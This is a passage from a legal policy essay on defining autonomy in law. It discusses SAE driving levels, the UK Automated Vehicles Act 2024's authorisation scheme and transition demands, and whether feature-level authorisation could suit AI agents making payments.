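Lawmakers who regulate specific actions also have to anticipate them. A law about payments does not cover an agent that deletes a company's files. General negligence law can fill some of these gaps after harm occurs, but it does not require anyone to test the agent beforehand.

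#### Roles, permission and lists

A law can also attach duties to a role someone has accepted or to permission someone has given, as Warner's bill does. Permission from a public authority gives more certainty than a user's, because a company can check whether it has a licence. The authority still needs criteria for granting the licence and has to pay people to apply them.

If legislators must have definitions, Casey and Lemley prefer short-lived ones that regulators write and can replace. A list that a regulator maintains is one way to do this. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the transport secretary must list the vehicles he or she considers capable of driving themselves safely, and an insurer becomes directly liable for accidents a listed vehicle causes while driving itself. Drivers and insurers can check the list without having to judge the technology.

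The drawback is that a minister or regulator can extend or remove duties without a new statute. The EU's governments deleted such a power from the AI Act. Lists of broad techniques, unlike lists of particular car models, also leave room for argument about what each heading covers.

### The driving levels and the Automated Vehicles Act

Driving is the most promising field for a narrow definition. SAE International, an engineering organisation, has developed six widely used levels of driving automation:

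- Level 0: the human does all the driving.
- Level 1: the car has a single assistance feature.
- Level 2: the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged.
- Level 3: the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over.
- Level 4: the car needs no driver under certain conditions.
- Level 5: the car needs no driver under any conditions.

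Schuett suggested that legislators could use these levels to define the scope of rules on autonomous driving. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission examined the subject for more than three years and decided against this. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), which summarises their recommendations, draws heavily on SAE's work but does not tie the law to any level.

In their full report, available from the Scottish Law Commission, the commissions found the division between Levels 3 and 4 "far from clear cut". Engineers often draw the line at a car's ability to reach a safe state without human help. But stopping in the middle of a lane can count as a safe state, and some Level 3 cars can do that too.

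The commissions focused on the human instead of the technology. A very good assistance feature may resemble a self-driving one technically, but the person in the driving seat either has to pay attention or does not. Once the law allows people to look away, it cannot fairly punish them for missing a hazard. The commissions also cited research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it themselves.

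#### Authorisation in place of a general definition

Parliament adopted much of this approach in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". To pass the self-driving test, a vehicle must be designed or adapted to travel this way and able to do so safely and legally.

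Like UETA's drafters, Parliament defined the machine partly by the absence of a human, but the British definition is more specific about what the human is not doing. A vehicle's status also depends on authorisation by the transport secretary, who decides whether it passes the test, and the authorisation takes effect when it enters a public register. The authorisation must identify the self-driving feature, explain how to switch it on and off, and specify where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes the test. A car could therefore be self-driving on a motorway but not in a village.

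Authorisation deals with several of the premises at once. Autonomy still comes in degrees and depends on the setting, but an official decides in advance what legal effect it has for a particular feature and setting. A company of good repute and financial standing must also take responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. If an update makes the vehicle unsafe, the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Manufacturers have a reason to seek authorisation, because it lets them sell a car whose owner may legally stop watching the road.

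The commissions also found a useful middle position between constant supervision and none, in which the person must respond only to a "transition demand", a clear warning from the self-driving car to take over within a set time. They borrowed SAE's comparison with a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having watched it. They criticised German and French rules that also require users to notice obvious problems or emergency vehicles.

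The Act's vague terms are in its standard for authorising vehicles. A vehicle travels safely if it meets an "acceptably safe standard", and the government must write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In its consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026), the Department for Transport reported that an earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and that people at its workshops also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

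The department proposes to make the phrase testable through behaviours such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. It notes that the Dutch vehicle authority uses a more concrete benchmark, the proficiency a driver needs to enter training as a driving examiner. Disagreement about these standards may delay an authorisation, but it should not leave owners unsure whether the law allows them to look away, because they can rely on the authorisation. This answers Schuett better than leaving the problem to judges, because an expert body resolves the uncertainty before anyone drives.

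#### Why the success is still only possible

Nobody can yet tell whether the scheme works, because the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, which requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

One part of the Act, the rules on permits for automated passenger services, has applied since 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*). Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service that September, but with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more self-driving*, 2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars have private hire licences,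 which require a human driver, and that the new permit route had not yet been used.

Under the Act's definition, a car does not travel autonomously while its driver is watching the road and ready to intervene, however much of the driving the software does. The definition is clear, but it does not make drivers more attentive, and it leaves them in the position that worried the commissions, watching a machine that may need help only rarely.

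#### Whether the model would suit AI agents

Driving is easier to regulate than most uses of AI agents. Cars already need approval and registration, human drivers provide a benchmark, and the main danger is obvious. An office agent may do many different jobs, and its provider may change the underlying model several times a year.

Legislators could still copy the idea of authorising a feature instead of a whole machine. A regulator might authorise an agent's payment feature for groceries up to $200 a week, name the company responsible for it, and relieve the user of liability for errors within those limits. The agent could issue the equivalent of a transition demand when a price looked wrong, so the user would not have to inspect every basket. But the regulator would have to test each payment feature and decide which updates required a new test. Such testing might be worthwhile for a program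 that trades with people's savings. For a program that buys groceries, though, a compulsory spending limit would be much cheaper and would not require anyone to measure autonomy.
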